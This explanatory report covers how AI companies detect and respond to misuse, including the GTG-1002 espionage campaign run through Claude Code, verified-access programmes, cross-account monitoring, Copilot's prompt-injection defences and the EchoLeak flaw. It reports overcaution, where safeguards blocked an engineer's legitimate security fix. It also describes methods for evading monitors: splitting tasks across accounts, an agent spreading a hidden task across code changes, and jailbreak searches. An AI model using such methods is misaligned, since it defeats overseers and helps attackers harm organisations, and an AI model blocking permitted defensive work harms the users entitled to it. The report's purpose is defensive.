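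The reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. A question about a past mass shooting could come from a student, a novelist, a frightened parent or someone planning an attack. The monitors can detect dangerous instructions in an answer fairly well, but inferring from one exchange whether the person intends to use them is much harder. OpenAI says it uses human review because automated systems may pick up a signal without fully capturing "intent or nuance".

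A reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation or send it for more detailed human review. For a serious violation, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the user's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Investigators use structured criteria to assess signs of serious real-world harm. When they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies law enforcement. The criteria are deliberately flexible because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack in a conversation.

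Instead of banning a user suspected of misusing Astra in biology or hacking, OpenAI can monitor the account more closely, move it to the stricter refusals, invite the user to apply for verified access, or withdraw only the most advanced capabilities. These intermediate steps matter because the reviewer will often be unsure whether the user is misusing the model. Stricter refusals are easy to reverse, but a wrongly banned researcher may simply leave.

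There is little evidence on how good these decisions are. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for judging the number (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). This number could reflect careful selection from many alerts or a very cautious policy. It also doesn't show how many of the people referred were planning violence. OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), which may make the figure easier to interpret.

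Users can appeal a ban, and OpenAI reviews those appeals. Its account of the process omits how often appeals succeed, how long cases wait, and how often two reviewers agree. Appeal results would be useful but imperfect evidence of whether bans were correct, since some guilty users appeal and some innocent ones don't.

Tests of ChatGPT agent provide a little indirect evidence on agreement. Sixteen red teamers with relevant doctorates submitted 110 sets of conversations they considered unsafe, plus 69 they considered safe but worth a second look. Only 16 of the 179 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI reviewed those 16 by hand, decided that some contained only permitted content, and fixed the rest. The red teamers had a reason to submit doubtful cases, so these figures don't give an agreement rate, but they do suggest that even specialists can disagree about which content is unsafe.

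How much a delay matters depends on what the user is trying to do. In its threat model for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI assumed that someone making a biological weapon would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, so a reviewer who took two days to open the case could still be in time. Hacking can be much faster. OpenAI described a supervised test in which Astra, working with up to 64 subordinate agents, found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and built a working exploit within 12 hours. When misuse is that fast, the automated safeguards have to stop the attack, and a person can ban the account and help investigate afterwards.

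Models already do part of the reviewing. Astra accounts that reach a risk threshold may first get a "deeper automated review", and only certain cases go to a person. A model can read a long history in seconds and does not get tired. But it may also share blind spots with the monitors that raised the alert, as the two Claude judges in Yang's experiment did, and it cannot find accounts the monitors missed if it only reviews those they flagged. OpenAI could estimate how often each problem occurs by having people review random samples of dismissed and unflagged accounts, although rare attacks would require very large samples.

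### Alert fatigue

Security operations centres have the same problem with false alarms. Analysts who spend most of the day closing false alerts tend to work faster and less carefully, and may miss a real one. This is called alert fatigue. At 2 per cent precision, a reviewer would on average close 49 false alerts for each real one. A long queue makes a true alert more likely to go unnoticed, like the first one at the federal agency with the map servers.

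Much of the centres' routine also applies to AI systems. The centres combine related alerts, deal with the most serious first and follow a runbook, a written procedure for a given kind of incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a similar plan for AI safety incidents. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether each report is an incident and how severe it is, then look for the root cause, contain the damage and determine whether the law requires them to notify anyone. This resembles the procedure NIST recommends for ordinary computer incidents.

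OpenAI's reviewers have more trouble getting context than network analysts do. An analyst who sees an administrator copying a database at midnight can phone to ask why, but OpenAI's reviewers mostly have to rely on what a user they don't know says. A false alarm in a security operations centre mostly wastes an analyst's time, while one at OpenAI may lead an employee to read an innocent person's private conversation. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information and binds them to confidentiality, which reduces the intrusion but doesn't remove it.

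### Verified access for security professionals

Developers can supply the missing context by checking who the user is before the conversation starts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists user verification and tiered access among the common protections for advanced models. OpenAI also has a programme for biologists, in which it checks their institution and intended use. The programme allows more dual-use help but still blocks the most dangerous kinds.

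OpenAI's programme for security work is called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak. Organisations apply for their teams, and individuals verify their identity. Members of a tier called Daybreak Blue get a version with fewer refusals. Tests in OpenAI's system card show how much this changes for Astra:

| Share of tasks completed | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits that prove a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
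| Authorised attack testing | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The same model completes very different shares of the work depending on the user's access, a difference that a classifier seeing only the prompt could not reproduce. The programme still leaves some limits in place, and with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of tasks in a broader test that included work outside the programme's scope.

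As in network security, verified access bases permissions on a person's identity and role, and attackers can get around it by stealing an account. Verified users can also misuse their own access. For example, a real security consultant can attack a company that never hired them. OpenAI counts both compromised trusted accounts and work outside the approved scope among its threats, so it continues to monitor verified users and requires individual members to turn on extra account security to use Daybreak Blue.

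Anthropic has a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. A software engineer describes trying to use Claude without it in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). Claude Code had found a security flaw in the engineer's own product, with a one-line fix, when Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work. The engineer had several objections to applying for an exemption:

- A decision takes several business days, and Anthropic may still say no.
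- The applicant has to provide an identity card or passport, which could leak.
- The applicant loses any exemption from data retention, so Anthropic may store confidential code.
- Criminals don't apply. They use openly downloadable models from which someone has removed the safeguards.

The complaint about delay is hard to answer because a company may need to fix a newly discovered flaw that day. OpenAI expected Astra's protections at launch to "create more friction than we ultimately intend", and warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. It accepted this because the same abilities could help someone break into critical systems. It plans to widen access in stages as its verification and monitoring improve. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also argues for getting advanced AI to defenders quickly, because their current advantage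 over attackers may be temporary. That is a good argument for verified access, but also for approving people in hours instead of days.

Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, and they give investigators someone to contact. Data retention probably helps investigators too. A monitor can screen each answer without storing it, and OpenAI did this for GPT-5 customers whose contracts ruled out retention. But investigators need a record of what a verified tester did to check whether the tester stayed within an agreed scope. The companies could reduce the burden on users by storing less data, deleting it sooner and letting an outside body check identities, though a bank or hospital might still be unable to share its code.

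The objection about criminals is strongest for simple flaws. The engineer eventually switched to GLM 5.3, an openly downloadable model, which confirmed the flaw and helped fix it. Anthropic's block had delayed a defender, while an attacker could have gotten the same help from a free model. Verification is easier to justify when the guarded model can do something that free ones cannot, such as Astra's attack on the hardened operating system. Companies could therefore reserve the checks for those abilities and answer simpler requests from anyone, if their classifiers can tell the two apart.

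## The espionage campaign found in Anthropic's usage logs

Answering simple requests from anyone carries some risk, because an attacker can build an intrusion out of simple requests. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered a group doing this with Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state with high confidence. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group tried to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

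### How Anthropic noticed and responded

Anthropic noticed the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm, according to Logan Graham's testimony in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Graham leads the company's Frontier Red Team. Anthropic looks for suspicious use with several systems, including classifiers for hacking and YARA rules. A YARA rule is a signature that lists strings of text or bytes and specifies which combinations count as a match. One of these systems raised an alert, and staff began investigating immediately.

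Graham did not specify in testimony which system detected the attack. If it was a YARA rule, an old technique, signature matching, caught one of the most automated attacks documented by then. The November report attributes the discovery to "the sustained nature of the attack", which sounds more like a build-up of suspicious activity than a single match.

The investigation took ten days. Staff used Claude to work through the data and banned accounts as they found them, though Anthropic has not published how many. Banning each account immediately limits the damage, but it can warn the attackers before investigators have found their other accounts. Network defenders face the same choice when they find one infected machine and suspect others. Anthropic also notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and shared information with the authorities, industry partners and other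 AI developers.

Two weeks compares reasonably well with the response of the federal agency with the map servers, which didn't contain anything until 20 days after the break-in. Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, also considers two weeks fast for a campaign this hard to detect, but worries about how much an automated attacker can do in that time. The group's software made several requests per second at its busiest.

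### Ordinary requests in an unusual pattern

The group had built a program that ran the attacks and used Claude for the individual steps. An operator entered a target, and the program divided the work into small technical tasks for separate instances of Claude. One instance might check which services a server was running, while another sorted the contents of a database. Security testers routinely ask for help with both tasks and use the same open-source tools as the group did. The operators also claimed to work for legitimate security firms, much like the hackers in Talos's logs. They spread the tasks over many accounts, and the program kept the overall plan and results outside any one conversation.

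Individual requests contained little evidence of the campaign, but the records of many requests together contained more. The operators used the accounts to target about 30 unrelated organisations in several countries. The requests came faster than a person could type them. Claude received large amounts of data and produced much less text, which suggested that it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining something to a reader. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* adds that the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday.

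An honest testing firm could show any one of these signs, since it may automate its work and keep office hours. Attacks on 30 organisations that had not hired the firm would be harder to explain. The working hours were probably more useful for identifying the group than for detecting it.

The number of techniques GTG-1002 used would not have distinguished it from less dangerous accounts. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques and the median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

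Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The score adds these instead of multiplying them, so an account with working malware but no known victim still gets a substantial score. GTG-1002 scored 100, largely because it had chained its techniques into a mostly automatic operation. But Anthropic published this scoring method after it knew about the campaign, so the result is weak evidence that the score would have exposed the group in advance.

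### Connecting sessions and accounts

Network defenders do similar work when they correlate logs, combining records from many machines to reconstruct what one intruder did. For an AI service, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The company records each request's time, account, text, tool calls and classifier scores, along with account details such as the payment method and network address. A network team collects comparable logs from firewalls, servers and endpoint tools. To find abusive users behind a shared account on its Azure OpenAI service, Microsoft relies on customers to identify them, as OpenAI does with its safety identifier.
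2. Software condenses the records. Anthropic's tool Clio extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as its topic and the number of exchanges, as Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) explains. Network tools convert logs from different products into common fields. They can copy an address exactly, whereas a language model may summarise a conversation wrongly.
3. Software groups the results. Clio puts conversations on similar topics together and gives each group a title and a summary. Investigators can also group accounts that share a payment card or an address, which is closer to how network analysts connect events.
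4. The company looks for groups or users with suspicious patterns. On Azure OpenAI, Microsoft considers how often harmful content appears in a customer's prompts and answers, and how severe it is.
5. An analyst reads the suspicious cases, looks for innocent explanations and searches for more accounts with the same features. The analyst can then ban accounts and warn victims. A network analyst can also disconnect an infected machine, but Anthropic can only cut off the attacker's access to Claude. It cannot remove an intruder from a victim's network.

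Weak evidence about individual accounts can become strong evidence when the accounts are linked. In the invented service from the previous section, an innocent user gets a false alert about once in 100 days, and an account goes to review after three alerts in a day. An attacker with 40 accounts could set off two alerts a day on each without triggering a review. Together, those accounts would have 80 alerts a day, while 40 innocent users would average about 0.4 false alerts.

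This comparison works only if something other than the alerts connects the accounts, such as a payment card. If the company picked 40 accounts because they had alerts, it would find many alerts among them. Even a shared card can mislead, since it might belong to a security firm with 40 testers.

Giving a monitor a longer history may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over a series of proposed code changes. Monitors that only received more of the history missed the task, while one that tracked growing suspicion caught it.

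*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) applies the same idea across accounts, in a service with tens of thousands of users where an attacker can open as many accounts as needed. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that such monitors succeed when they can observe the history that the attacker's accounts share. If one attacker with ten accounts and ten unrelated users leave exactly the same records, any monitor must flag both groups equally often, so catching 90 per cent of such attackers would mean flagging 90 per cent of such innocent groups. Telling them apart takes better evidence about who controls the accounts, because no classifier can distinguish identical records.

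### The recommendation to monitor batches of traffic

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, recommended that developers look for suspicious patterns across batches of traffic as well as checking single exchanges. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated attack got past classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI but set off a large number of flags in the process. The accompanying paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, concludes that an effective defence has to use those flags.

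AISI ran the attack on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. It expects that repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned, so the result does not establish that an ordinary customer could have completed the attack. The result also shows that the classifiers' protection depends partly on account enforcement.

Login systems work on the same principle when they lock an account after too many wrong passwords. Attackers responded by trying a few common passwords on each of many accounts, so defenders had to count failures across the whole organisation. AI companies would have to do the same for jailbreak attempts spread over many accounts. A finished jailbreak may set off few flags or none, so the company has the best chance of noticing the attacker while they are still searching for one that works.

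### The missing indicators

Security researchers criticised Anthropic's November report for leaving out indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, said it contained no actionable intelligence and that existing tools could already detect the techniques. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who complained that defenders got no indicators. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, who called the announcement a "marketing stunt". Jen Easterly, a former CISA director, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted prompts, code samples and details of what had failed.

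The practical objection is the strongest. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without indicators, other organisations could not tell whether they had also been victims. Lee argues that the targets' security teams never saw the opening stages because these took place in Anthropic's systems. That is true of the planning and the writing of attack code, but Claude also scanned the targets' networks. Those scans could have left traces in the targets' logs, which a defender with a list of addresses might have found.

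Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop. Klein's reply answers the charge that Anthropic kept the evidence to itself, but private sharing does not help a hospital or small manufacturer with no such agreement. Anthropic had other indicators to share, so the lack of a signature for the prompts was not what stopped it from publishing evidence.

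### What AI companies can share

An attack that uses a language model still involves ordinary computers. Its network addresses, domains and malware hashes work like any other indicators, and anyone can search for them. Other evidence, such as how the attackers paid for accounts or which instructions they reused, exists only on the AI company's side and is useful mainly to other AI companies.

Anthropic has since published more detail about misuse. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes addresses, domains and malware names for several operations. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, it also contains snippets of malicious code and prompts. For a network of fake dating apps, Anthropic published the operators' domains and app package names, but sent the details of how the apps evaded store review to Apple and Google.

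Some reused prompts can serve as signatures. In several influence operations, operators reused the same instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Another AI company could search for such a file until the operators rewrote it, which would be easy. The indicators near the bottom of the Pyramid of Pain are also becoming less durable. For example, a Russian-speaking espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it.

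The shared vocabulary for behaviour, at the top of the pyramid, has gaps. Guru and colleagues found that ATT&CK had no identifiers for an AI agent that chains the stages of an attack together or changes course without a person. They are discussing additions with MITRE. Until ATT&CK includes them, companies have to describe this behaviour in prose, which other organisations' software cannot match as easily as a technique number.

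Sharing can also help attackers, especially when it explains how a jailbreak worked. When Anthropic gave outside partners summaries of how people used Claude, it kept most descriptions of misuse but removed those that explained how users had got around the safeguards. That seems a sensible general rule, although defenders at other AI companies probably need some of the removed details.

### Stolen keys and replaceable accounts

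The September report also shows attackers making accounts less reliable as evidence. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use a model. The hacktivist's software rotated among the keys, and its traffic mixed with that of the keys' legitimate owners.

A stolen key is tied to a real customer's payment details and history, so checks for newly opened or linked accounts will probably miss it. Checking for changes in the key's usage works better, as Denning's user profiles did for computer accounts in 1987. Once the company finds the theft, it can replace the key without banning the customer, much as a network administrator resets a stolen password.

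Other attackers open more accounts. Anthropic accuses operators affiliated with Alibaba of training their own models on Claude's answers without permission. At its peak, the operators' traffic was nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 900 a day per account, which might not look unusual for an automated coding tool. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

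Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them and act against them together, instead of banning them one at a time. It can also require suspicious users to verify their identity. It still depends on outsiders for some evidence. For example, it first identified a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from investigators at INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, who also helped confirm who was involved.

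### Keeping prompts and protecting their authors

An investigator who finds a new pattern wants to search old prompts for it, just as a network team searches old logs for a newly published address. That search is possible only if the company has kept the prompts, which may contain medical questions, unpublished research or a customer's source code.

The September report gives an example of how sensitive these records can be. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese AI companies, had been secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. In those requests, Anthropic's investigators found live passwords for a Russian government database and camera footage used to track an individual. The people who wrote the requests had probably never agreed to send anything to Anthropic.

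Clio is meant to let analysts learn from conversations while exposing less of them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes its safeguards. A model extracts facets of each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar conversations and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50. Another model checks the remaining summaries for private information. An analyst can learn, without opening a conversation, that many people are asking for help with a certain kind of scam.

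Looking across many conversations can reveal misuse that no single conversation would. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* describes accounts that asked Claude for text to raise websites' search rankings. They worded their requests carefully, apparently to avoid Anthropic's normal filters, but Anthropic's Clio tool exposed the coordination. *Clio* (2024) reports that Anthropic also uses the tool to find subjects on which its classifiers flag too much or too little.

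The privacy measures also make attackers harder to catch. Discarding small groups protects a person with an unusual illness, but it can hide an attacker who has had only 30 conversations. Staff also can't tell from an anonymous summary which account to ban. Anthropic therefore runs a different version for safety work, whose results staff can trace to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that only a small number of authorised employees can view these results.

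Clio's summaries are more private, but *CLIOPATRA* found that an attacker could still extract private information from them. Removing names and grouping conversations reduces the risk but does not guarantee that a summary won't expose someone.

Microsoft relies more on access controls. Its reviewers can open flagged Azure OpenAI prompts only from secured workstations and after a manager approves the request. Reviewers for services hosted in the European Economic Area are also located there. Some customers can get an exemption from human review. A law firm or hospital may need one, but the exemption also makes a key stolen from such a customer more attractive to an attacker.

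A company could keep the full text for a short time and account details, classifier scores and summaries for longer. Investigators could then still find linked accounts and repeated alerts months later, but they would be less able to check whether the requests were malicious. Without the prompts, a campaign like GTG-1002's would be hard to tell from legitimate testing.

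## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the security operations centre

A company that builds an assistant on someone else's model usually cannot retrain the model or read its activations, but it controls what the assistant may read, which tools it may use and what it records. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) similarly makes the supplier responsible for the model and its built-in safeguards, and the company responsible for managing its prompts, filtering within its own application and detecting incidents.

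Microsoft 365 Copilot is a good example because Microsoft has described the product's defences in some detail. Copilot is an office assistant that answers questions by searching the user's emails, documents and chats. Anyone who can email the user can put text in front of the model, so prompt injection is a serious risk.

### Probabilistic and deterministic defences

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences but uses both kinds, because detecting prompt injection deterministically is an unsolved research problem.

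Prompt hardening is the simplest probabilistic defence. The developer writes the system prompt so that the model is less likely to follow instructions in the material it reads. Microsoft also uses a technique called Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text to help the model tell it apart from the user's request. It has three modes:

- Delimiting puts a random marker before and after the untrusted text.
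- Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, so a line in a CV might become "Managed^a^team^of^six".
- Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which the model can decode but which looks nothing like the user's request.

In each mode, the system prompt also tells the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text. The modes differ in how easy they are to add, how well they prevent injection and how much they interfere with the task. For example, a model that has to decode a CV before summarising it may make more mistakes.

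Prompt Shields, Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection, checks text before the model answers. Microsoft trained it on known techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. Other companies can use it as a service in their own applications, which have to block flagged text or handle it another way.

A company can also run its own guard model. It can then choose the threshold and keep the text on its own servers, but its staff have to test and update the guard. The guard also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker may be able to manipulate it, and it may miss some of the same attacks as the other layers.

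Microsoft assumes that some injections will get past all of this, so it also uses deterministic defences. The most basic is to restrict permissions, because Copilot cannot leak a file it cannot open. For example, an administrator can label confidential files and stop Copilot from summarising them. Microsoft also blocks routes that could let data out, such as certain images and links in Copilot's answers. When the researcher Johann Rehberger reported one such route, Microsoft blocked it and then looked for others like it.

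For some of the remaining risks, Microsoft relies on the user's consent. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. The wait for approval is deterministic, but the safeguard still depends on the user's judgement, and someone approving the fiftieth draft of the day may not read it closely.

Microsoft compares this approach to measures that stop a programming bug from leading to a break-in. One of its examples is address space layout randomisation, which loads parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory so that an attacker doesn't know where to find them. An attacker may still guess correctly, so classical security also relies partly on probabilistic defences.

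### The Copilot flaw of 2025

On 11 June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a critical flaw in Copilot, listed as CVE-2025-32711. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could have used an email to make Copilot send out sensitive information from the user's earlier chats. The user would not have had to open the email or click on anything. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* says contracts, internal messages and financial data were also at risk.

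Aim Security, the firm that found the flaw, got past both Microsoft's prompt injection classifier and its rule-based controls. Those controls included a Content Security Policy, which lists the sites from which a browser may load content, and the removal of images and links. A deterministic control guarantees only what its rule covers, and these rules did not fully cover the attack.

Developers can still repair a rule more completely than a classifier. If a malicious email exposes a gap in a rule about outgoing data, they can close that gap for every possible wording of the email. Retraining a classifier on the same email only makes it more likely to catch the next malicious email.

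Aim Security had reported the flaw in January, and Microsoft fixed it in May. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability database, includes CISA's assessment from 14 June, which records no exploitation. Copilot runs only on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install, but they also could not have fixed the flaw themselves in the months before May. The federal agency with the map servers, by contrast, was vulnerable until its own staff patched them.

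The entry contains two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both organisations rated the flaw as easy to exploit and a serious threat to confidentiality. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also assumed that the damage could extend beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, recognised a pattern he had already seen in a dozen products. He calls it the "lethal trifecta", in which a system has access to private data, reads text from attackers and can send data out. It is useful to check any company's assistant for these three conditions, because removing one prevents this kind of theft. The recruiting assistant has to read strangers' CVs and needs the company's records, so the easiest thing to remove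 is its ability to send email without approval.

### Why SQL injection has a cleaner fix

An SQL database takes commands written as text. Suppose that a recruiter types a city into a search form. The programmer can pass it to the database in two ways:

```
Joined:         "SELECT name FROM applicants WHERE city = '" + city + "'"
Parameterised:  "SELECT name FROM applicants WHERE city = ?"    with the city sent separately
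```

With the joined version, the database receives a single string and has to parse the command out of it, so someone can type a "city" that changes the command. With the parameterised version, the database has the command before it handles the city, and treats whatever the user typed as a value to look up. This works against every possible input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

A language model has no equivalent of the question mark. Spotlighting marks where the CVs begin and end, but the model has only learned to take account of such marks, and no separate mechanism enforces them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the National Cyber Security Centre post mentioned earlier, David C doubts that developers will ever have an equally complete fix, so he advises them to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do. He adds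 that a language model may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is too high.

SQL injection also shows that a clean fix can take a long time to spread. Attackers have used the technique since the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, after many developers had built SQL into their websites without protecting them. Better defaults made the flaw rare only after about another decade of break-ins. David C worries that companies are now adding language models to most of their applications in the same way.

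However, his argument is about the model, and ordinary software around it can still provide some guarantees. He cites a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger cannot open the user's calendar, so Copilot could not open it either while handling the stranger's email. This is safe, but it also blocks actions the user may want, such as checking whether they are free when a new client suggests meeting.

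Microsoft's researchers have developed a more flexible system called FIDES. It uses information-flow control, an older technique in which software labels each piece of data and restricts where it can go. For example, FIDES could label the stranger's email "untrusted" and the calendar "confidential". The assistant could then read both, but FIDES would stop it from sending anything outside the company until the user approved.

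### Whether catching 99 per cent is enough

Willison, among others, has long argued that a filter that catches 99 per cent of attacks is not secure enough, because attackers look for the ones it misses. No one would accept a database that ran a stranger's command once in a hundred attempts, especially when parameterised queries can prevent it every time.

People usually reply that even an imperfect filter makes attacks take more effort and warns the defender. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker would need 100 attempts on average and would cause 99 alerts before the first success. David C similarly argues that monitoring may reveal attackers early through failed tool calls, since they will probably have to refine their attacks.

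This reply works better for some systems than for others. Someone who wants to jailbreak a shop's own support assistant has to practise on that assistant, where the shop can see the failures. But an attacker may be able to buy a Copilot subscription and practise on that. The failed attempts would appear in the attacker's logs and perhaps Microsoft's, while the victim would receive only the email that worked.

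A filter that catches 99 per cent of attacks is therefore a poor reason to give an assistant both access to confidential contracts and an open route to the internet. But it is well worth having when a missed attack would do little damage, or when permissions limit the damage. Willison's objection applies most strongly to companies that buy a filter and leave permissions unchanged. David C similarly warns against any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

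### Classifier alerts in ordinary monitoring

Until October 2025, Copilot could block a prompt injection without the customer's security team learning of the attempt. *How Microsoft Defender helps security teams detect prompt injection attacks* (Nakibly, 2025) describes how Microsoft added the results from Copilot's classifiers to Defender, its security monitoring product. In the activity log, `JailbreakDetected` is true when a classifier flagged the user's own prompt, and `XPIADetected` is true when it flagged instructions in a SharePoint file, which the log also identifies.

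A security operations centre can then combine these results with the evidence it already has. Defender raises an alert when an attempt comes from a user, internet address or session that other evidence has marked as risky. A flagged prompt from an employee's usual laptop may be curiosity, but the same prompt ten minutes after a login from an unfamiliar country could mean someone has stolen the employee's password. Combining the evidence also reduces false alerts.

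Nakibly suggests disabling the user as one response. This makes sense for a stolen account, but not for an employee whose only mistake was to ask Copilot about a malicious file. In that case the analyst should isolate the file, find out who wrote it and check who else has opened it.

In June 2026 Microsoft published a playbook for investigating Copilot. The investigator first establishes who used the assistant, when, and through which service, then finds out what data it opened, and only then interprets the alerts. This order is sensible because the classifier may raise false alerts or miss a real attack. With the 2025 flaw, for example, the classifier missed the email, so a log of only flagged exchanges would have had no record of the attack. A log of every file and email that Copilot read could have helped.

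The company also has to know which assistants its employees use. In another playbook, Microsoft (2026) describes a finance analyst whose unapproved summarising tool follows instructions hidden in a link and produces a slanted summary of a news article. No data leaves the company and the analyst has done nothing unsafe, but a decision may depend on that summary. The playbook's five steps are to find the tools in use, monitor prompts, restrict access, investigate and keep reviewing. It recommends Microsoft products at each step, but the steps do not require them.

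Companies can also filter attacks before they reach an assistant. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) began previewing a filter that checks incoming email for prompt injection, with general release planned for September. It automatically quarantines only high-confidence detections, as a spam filter with a high threshold would.

### What to log

The Coalition for Secure AI says investigators need to know the time of each exchange, the user, the prompt and answer, the model's version, the documents it retrieved, the tools it called and an identifier that links records from different systems. Keeping the answer is especially important, because running the same prompt again may produce a different one.

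The list includes the model's confidence in its own answer but not a safety classifier's score and threshold. Both are worth adding, along with the versions of the classifier, system prompt and company policy.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, publishes conventions for naming many of these fields. In its conventions, a trace is the record of one request and consists of spans that share an identifier. Each span covers one operation, such as a call to the model or to a tool. A span for a model call can contain `gen_ai.request.model`, the model the application asked for, and `gen_ai.response.model`, the model that answered. These can differ if a supplier updates a model without changing the name customers use. Other fields hold token counts and tool names. The text of prompts and answers is optional because it may contain personal information.

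The common names let a company send records from several suppliers' models to the same monitoring system. They don't settle what counts as suspicious, and the company can add its own fields for that. For an online shop whose support assistant can issue refunds, an invented record that joins the spans of one request might look like this:

```
time                     2026-11-30T14:03:22Z
trace_id                 7f3a91
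user                     customer-48213
gen_ai.request.model     supplier-model
gen_ai.response.model    supplier-model-2026-10-02
system_prompt_version    31
policy_version           12
retrieved_docs           refund-policy, customer-email-9
classifier_version       guard-2.3
classifier_score         0.71
classifier_threshold     0.80
classifier_action        allow
gen_ai.tool.name         issue_refund
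tool_result              completed, £180
```

The classifier gave the exchange a fairly high score for suspicion, but it was below the threshold, so the refund went through. Without the threshold in the log, an investigator could not tell whether the classifier had worked as intended or someone had switched it off. Logging the scores of permitted exchanges also helps investigators estimate the effect of a new threshold. If 300 exchanges last week scored between 0.70 and 0.80, lowering the threshold to 0.70 would flag about 43 more a day.

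This calculation is not possible with a true-or-false field such as `JailbreakDetected`. An investigator also cannot recover text that the company chose not to keep. A Microsoft post on incident response advises companies to settle the conflict between privacy and investigation in advance, because the decision gets no easier during an incident.

### A runbook for a support assistant

Suppose that the shop's monitoring system raises an alert because one customer has received three refunds in an hour, and the classifier's score was just below the threshold each time. The person on duty could follow this runbook:

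1. Triage. Put one person in charge. Check the payment records to see whether money actually left, since a refused attempt is less urgent than an improper refund. Read the documents that the assistant retrieved to find out whether the customer or somebody else wrote the suspicious instructions. Search for the same account, address or wording elsewhere.
2. Save the evidence. Copy the prompts, answers, retrieved documents, tool calls, scores and version numbers before changing anything.
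3. Contain. Turn off automatic refunds, or require an employee to approve them, and leave order tracking on. If the harmful result is text and not an action, lower the classifier's threshold. Suspend the account if its owner appears to be the attacker.
4. Replay. Run the saved exchange 50 times in a test copy that cannot issue real refunds. Record how often the attack works, then try reworded versions.
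5. Repair. Start with a rule in the payment software, such as refusing any refund for an order that is not eligible. Then improve the system prompt and classifier, and report the jailbreak to the model's supplier.
6. Regression test. Repeat the replay on the repaired system, together with a set of ordinary customer requests. Keep all these cases and rerun them whenever the model, system prompt or threshold changes.
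7. Restore and watch. Turn automatic refunds back on for a small group of customers, then for everyone, and check the logs more often than usual for several weeks.
8. Review. Meet within two weeks to establish what happened and why the alert came only after the third refund. Update the runbook.

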